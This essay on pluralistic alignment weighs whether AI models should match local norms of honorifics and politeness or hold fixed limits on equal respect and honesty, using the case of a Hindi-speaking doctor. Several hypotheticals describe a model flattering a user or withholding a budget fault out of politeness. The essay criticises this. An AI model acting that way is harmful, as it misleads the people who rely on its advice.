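*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) makes a version of this argument about online advice. It argues that AI assistants respond in the same manner everywhere and erase differences in how communities judge a situation, which matters most where a community thinks people need to hear plainly what to do. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) support a more qualified version, in which people can steer a model towards a particular culture's outlook within an acceptable range. The main studies of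 Bengali, Javanese and Persian mostly assume that matching local norms is the right aim, because they score models against local usage or judgement.

### Unequal norms

A model that matches a community's norms also copies its inequalities. Hindi Wikipedia uses honorifics less often for women than for men, so a model that matched it would write respectfully about women less often than about men.

A defender of norm matching can reply that Wikipedia is the wrong baseline and that a model should match the norms people endorse. The two Hindi speakers whom Mukherjee and colleagues consulted treated men and women almost alike.

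That reply works only when people disapprove of their community's habits. The masters in Brown and Gilman's history who said T to their servants and expected V in return presumably saw nothing wrong with it.

Unequal forms of address can be fair. A Javanese grandchild speaks krama to a grandmother who answers in ngoko, but the grandchild may one day receive the same respect as a grandparent. A woman who receives fewer honorifics than her male colleagues can't expect to trade places with them in this way. Occupation is more like sex than age in this respect, because a cobbler can't count on moving into a higher-status job. One can therefore object to unequal respect for women without objecting to special respect for the old.

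### Whose norm?

Members of a community often disagree about its norms. Muslim and Hindu families in Bangladesh use different kinship terms, and some young Javanese speakers ignore the speech levels they learned at school.

One answer is to match the norms of smaller groups. A model could use *pishi* in a story about a Hindu family, and krama with a user who writes in krama. This works when the text identifies the family or the user's words show what they prefer. It is riskier when the model has to guess someone's religion or class from a name. It also requires data about each group, which researchers often lack even for widely spoken languages.

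The language of a conversation is weak evidence of which community the user belongs to. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared a model's moral judgements in several languages with surveys of people in different countries. The model's answers varied by language, but they did not preserve the moral differences between the countries. Similarly, a model could change its manner whenever a user switched to Bengali and still not distinguish users in Dhaka from users in Kolkata.

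Matching the majority can also turn a custom into a stereotype. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by a broad category can flatten the people it describes. *Whose Norms?* (2026) gives some evidence of this. In everyday cases involving privacy, practicality or personal freedom, models often enforced a named cultural norm where people were more willing to allow personal preference. Llama often treated register as adaptable, while Mistral treated it as a fixed cultural rule.

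Suppose a Javanese grandmother has told her grandson to stop using krama with her. A model that treats krama as a fixed rule would change his next message back into krama, against her wishes. Someone who defends matching community norms could fairly say that the model has misunderstood the norm, because the norm allows exceptions. But then researchers need to know both what each norm prescribes and how firm it is, and they can't learn how firm it is from a single expected answer per scene.

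### What custom cannot settle

A practice isn't right just because most people follow it, though common usage does determine what a pronoun conveys. Usage makes *ve chikitsak hain* the respectful way to say "She is a doctor" in Hindi. But even if speakers used that form less often for women than for men, that wouldn't show that women who are doctors deserve that respect less often.

Custom doesn't settle how honest a model should be either. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why, notes that many people approve of white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift. Anthropic still does not want Claude to tell white lies. A developer whose only standard was matching a community's norms would have no grounds for departing from custom in this way.

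Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to Claude's own sincere statements. The rules do not cover words that both sides understand to be a performance, as in taarof, where guests refuse food they want. Nor do they by themselves stop Claude from helping a user write a customary refusal. A harder case is when a user shows Claude a poem and custom calls for praise. If Claude thinks the poem is bad and the user would take the praise as sincere, praising it would be a white lie.

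Another objection is that honorifics depend on age, kinship and rank, which a chatbot doesn't have. But communities have norms for speaking to strangers, and speakers can say how they would like a machine to speak to them. The objection also doesn't apply when a model writes on someone's behalf. A letter to a future father-in-law comes from the user, so the user's age and place in the family determine the right forms.

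The objection is stronger when a model speaks in its own voice. Anthropic argues that Claude's position differs from any human's, partly because Claude talks with so many people that a seemingly harmless untruth could damage trust more widely. That argument is about honesty, but scale matters for honorifics too. A model that habitually uses plain forms for women may do so in thousands of articles, whereas an editor who does it for one woman affects only the article being edited.

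### One standard everywhere

A single case makes it easier to compare the alternatives to norm matching. Suppose a user asks for a Hindi biography of a female doctor who runs a clinic in Lucknow. The model can refer to her with respectful or plain forms. Later, the doctor asks in Hindi for criticism of her plan to open a second clinic. Her budget leaves out the salary of the doctor who would work there.

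A developer could apply one standard to every language and person, which in Hindi could mean using honorifics for everyone. Researchers would test this by changing the language or the person and checking that the treatment stayed the same.

The doctor would receive the same respect as a male colleague, but Reginald Dyer would also receive honorifics, which Hindi editors omit for him. A similar rule for "you" would make sisters in a story address each other as formally as strangers do.

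Using the same standard for every language works better for the business plan, because the salary is missing whether the doctor writes in Hindi or English, and the model should point this out in both cases. But if the standard also covers wording, criticism that sounds normal in English may sound rude in translation.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that particular groups of people write the principles that developers use to train models, so the models may reflect those groups' cultural perspectives. A standard that applies equally to everyone can still reflect the culture of the people who wrote it.

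### A set of acceptable forms

A more flexible target is any form that speakers find acceptable, as in the Bangla scenes that allowed two answers. Sorensen and colleagues offer a general way to define such a set. They borrow the term "Overton window" from politics, where it means the range of policies that the public considers acceptable. For a question *x*, the window is the set of reasonable answers *y*:

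W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Researchers could ask speakers which forms they accept and keep those with enough support, but the survey results wouldn't determine how much support is enough. Suppose 95 per cent of Hindi speakers accept the honorific for the doctor and 40 per cent accept the plain form. Both forms are acceptable with a threshold of 30 per cent, but only the honorific is with a threshold of 50 per cent.

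Sorensen and colleagues use "Overton pluralism" to describe a model that presents all the reasonable answers. A biography can't give several forms of the same verb, so the model would have to choose one acceptable form. But several answers could help with the business plan, because one adviser might favour a smaller clinic and another might favour waiting a year. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives.

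The missing salary is a matter of fact. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, meaning answers that people can verify conclusively or that nearly everyone accepts. They warn that a badly defined window of reasonable answers can create false balance. A reply that presented "the budget is complete" as one of several views would create that false balance.

Matching a community's norms can also miss gender bias in biographies. If honorific and plain forms are both acceptable, a model could use honorifics for every male doctor and plain forms for every female doctor, and each choice would still count as correct.

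### Matching the spread of usage

A model could instead reproduce the variation in what people say. Sorensen and colleagues call this distributional pluralism, meaning that the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. To match Hindi Wikipedia's overall rates, a model would use the respectful form 68 per cent of the time for the doctor and 82 per cent for a male colleague.

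*Modular Pluralism* (2024) measures this kind of match with the Jensen–Shannon distance. It compares the human shares *p* with the model's shares *q*, using the average of the two, *m*:

distance = √[½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)]

The distance is 0 if the model's answers have the same spread as people's and 1 if the two have nothing in common. The table gives the distance for three invented models, assuming that speakers accept both forms for everyone.

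| Invented model | Acceptable forms | Distance from Wikipedia, men | Distance from Wikipedia, women | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honorifics for everyone | 100% | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0 points |
| Honorifics at Wikipedia's rates | 100% | 0 | 0 | 14 points |
| Honorifics for men only | 100% | 0.31 | 0.69 | 100 points |

All three models score perfectly on acceptability, although the last never uses an honorific for a woman. Their distance scores differ, but the model that copies Wikipedia's gender gap scores best. The distance penalizes the model that treats everyone equally, and more for using honorifics for women than for using them for men.

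Matching the spread could also harm the doctor when she asks for advice. If 60 of 100 Hindi-speaking advisers would mention the missing salary and 40 would tactfully leave it out, a model that matched them would leave it out four times in ten. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model will repeat harmful answers as often as people give them. They also ask whose answers a general chatbot should match, and note that for many open-ended questions, perhaps nobody knows how often people give each answer.

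The approach suits large collections of text better than single replies. In a thousand Bangla stories, some aunts should say *tui* and others *tumi*. Sorensen and colleagues present early evidence that standard alignment methods can narrow the range of a model's answers, so current training may reduce this variation.

### Letting the user choose

Developers could avoid some of these disputes by letting users choose how polite the model is. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerable if its replies faithfully reflect the perspective that someone asks for. Researchers could measure this for honorifics by requesting each form and counting how often the model used it throughout its reply.

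This respects speakers who disagree with their community. The doctor could ask the model to address her with the formal *aap* and still be blunt about her plan. Anthropic says users can turn on extremely blunt feedback without diplomatic softening.

A user who states no preference still needs a default. The doctor in the biography isn't the user, so a rule that always followed the user would not protect her if someone who resented her asked for plain forms to belittle her. Sorensen and colleagues accept that someone has to decide which attributes users may steer a model towards.

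Choice also has limited value in the business plan case. The doctor can ask for blunter criticism if she suspects the model is holding back, but she may not suspect anything if she doesn't know the salary is missing. A user's choice also can't give the model an ability it lacks. The Javanese models, for example, wrote no better when their prompts explained when to use each speech level.

### Local forms with fixed limits

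A fifth option lets local speakers decide which forms are acceptable but sets two limits that local usage can't override. The model must not show someone less respect merely because of a trait such as sex or religion, and it must not hide important information to be polite.

In the biography, the doctor would receive an honorific if a man of the same age and standing would. Researchers could test this with pairs of prompts that differ only in the person's sex. Suppose that in 200 pairs, only the man receives an honorific in 20 and only the woman in 4:

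pairs treated differently = (20 + 4) ÷ 200 = 12%

net gap against women = (20 − 4) ÷ 200 = 8 percentage points

The first figure includes erratic choices that favour neither sex overall, and the second shows the bias.

In its reply about the business plan, the model could address the doctor as *aap*, praise her clinic first and describe the missing salary as something to look at again. But the reply would still have to make clear to her that her budget was incomplete. Researchers could test this as with the bakery's plan, by asking readers in each language which faults they noticed. They should report this result separately from the scores for manners, so that a high score for manners can't hide a failure to convey the faults.

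Manner and substance are not always easy to separate. Three paragraphs of praise before one sentence about the salary could leave the doctor too optimistic, even though the reply contains every fact. Researchers could catch some of these cases by asking readers how serious they thought the problem was.

Someone has to set the limits, so Pourdavood's concern applies to them too. Some communities may reject equal respect for women and men, and whether respect should depend on occupation is even harder to decide. But the developer would not necessarily be siding with outsiders against Hindi speakers, because Hindi speakers can disagree with each other.

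Equal respect should also apply mainly to what the model writes in its own voice. A novel about an unequal marriage may need a husband who uses a more familiar "you" with his wife than she uses with him. Anthropic's distinction between sincere statements and performances offers one way to allow for this.

Despite these problems, this is the best of the five targets. Applying one standard everywhere could also protect the doctor in both situations, but it would use the wrong forms for many other people. The other three could each produce an unequal biography, and none guarantees that she would learn about the salary.

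### What developers say they want

OpenAI's stated aims are close to following local forms within fixed limits. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that AI should reflect local norms and values, and allows localization to affect "language or tone" but not the substance or balance of facts. An earlier version of OpenAI's public rules for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), said that localization should never override its more binding principles, except to comply with the law.

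OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version adds a default of following relevant social norms. It also drops most of the detailed guidance on style, which should now adapt to people's preferences. But a model should not take a side merely because the user seems to want it to.

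For the doctor, this seems to mean that a model may adapt its manners to her but should not assume she wants a kinder verdict just because she uses Hindi. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a related passage from the new rules, in which OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the rules describe.

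Anthropic is less certain about differences between languages. It wants people from many ethical traditions to see Claude as "culturally savvy", but hopes that Claude's ethics will not depend on any one culture. It also wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". In its study of twenty languages, Anthropic says that the constitution does not specify how values such as warmth, caution and honesty should vary between languages, and that it isn't yet sure how much of the variation it found is desirable. Some of it may reflect local norms of conversation, but some may mean that Claude follows Anthropic's intentions more closely in some languages than in others, and so serves some communities less well.

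Anthropic says that deciding how Claude's values should vary would require understanding and weighing the views of the people who speak each language. Weighing those views doesn't mean always following them. If most Hindi speakers wanted gentler feedback, Claude could soften its wording. But Anthropic counts selective emphasis that creates a false impression as deception, so Claude would still have to tell the doctor about the missing salary.
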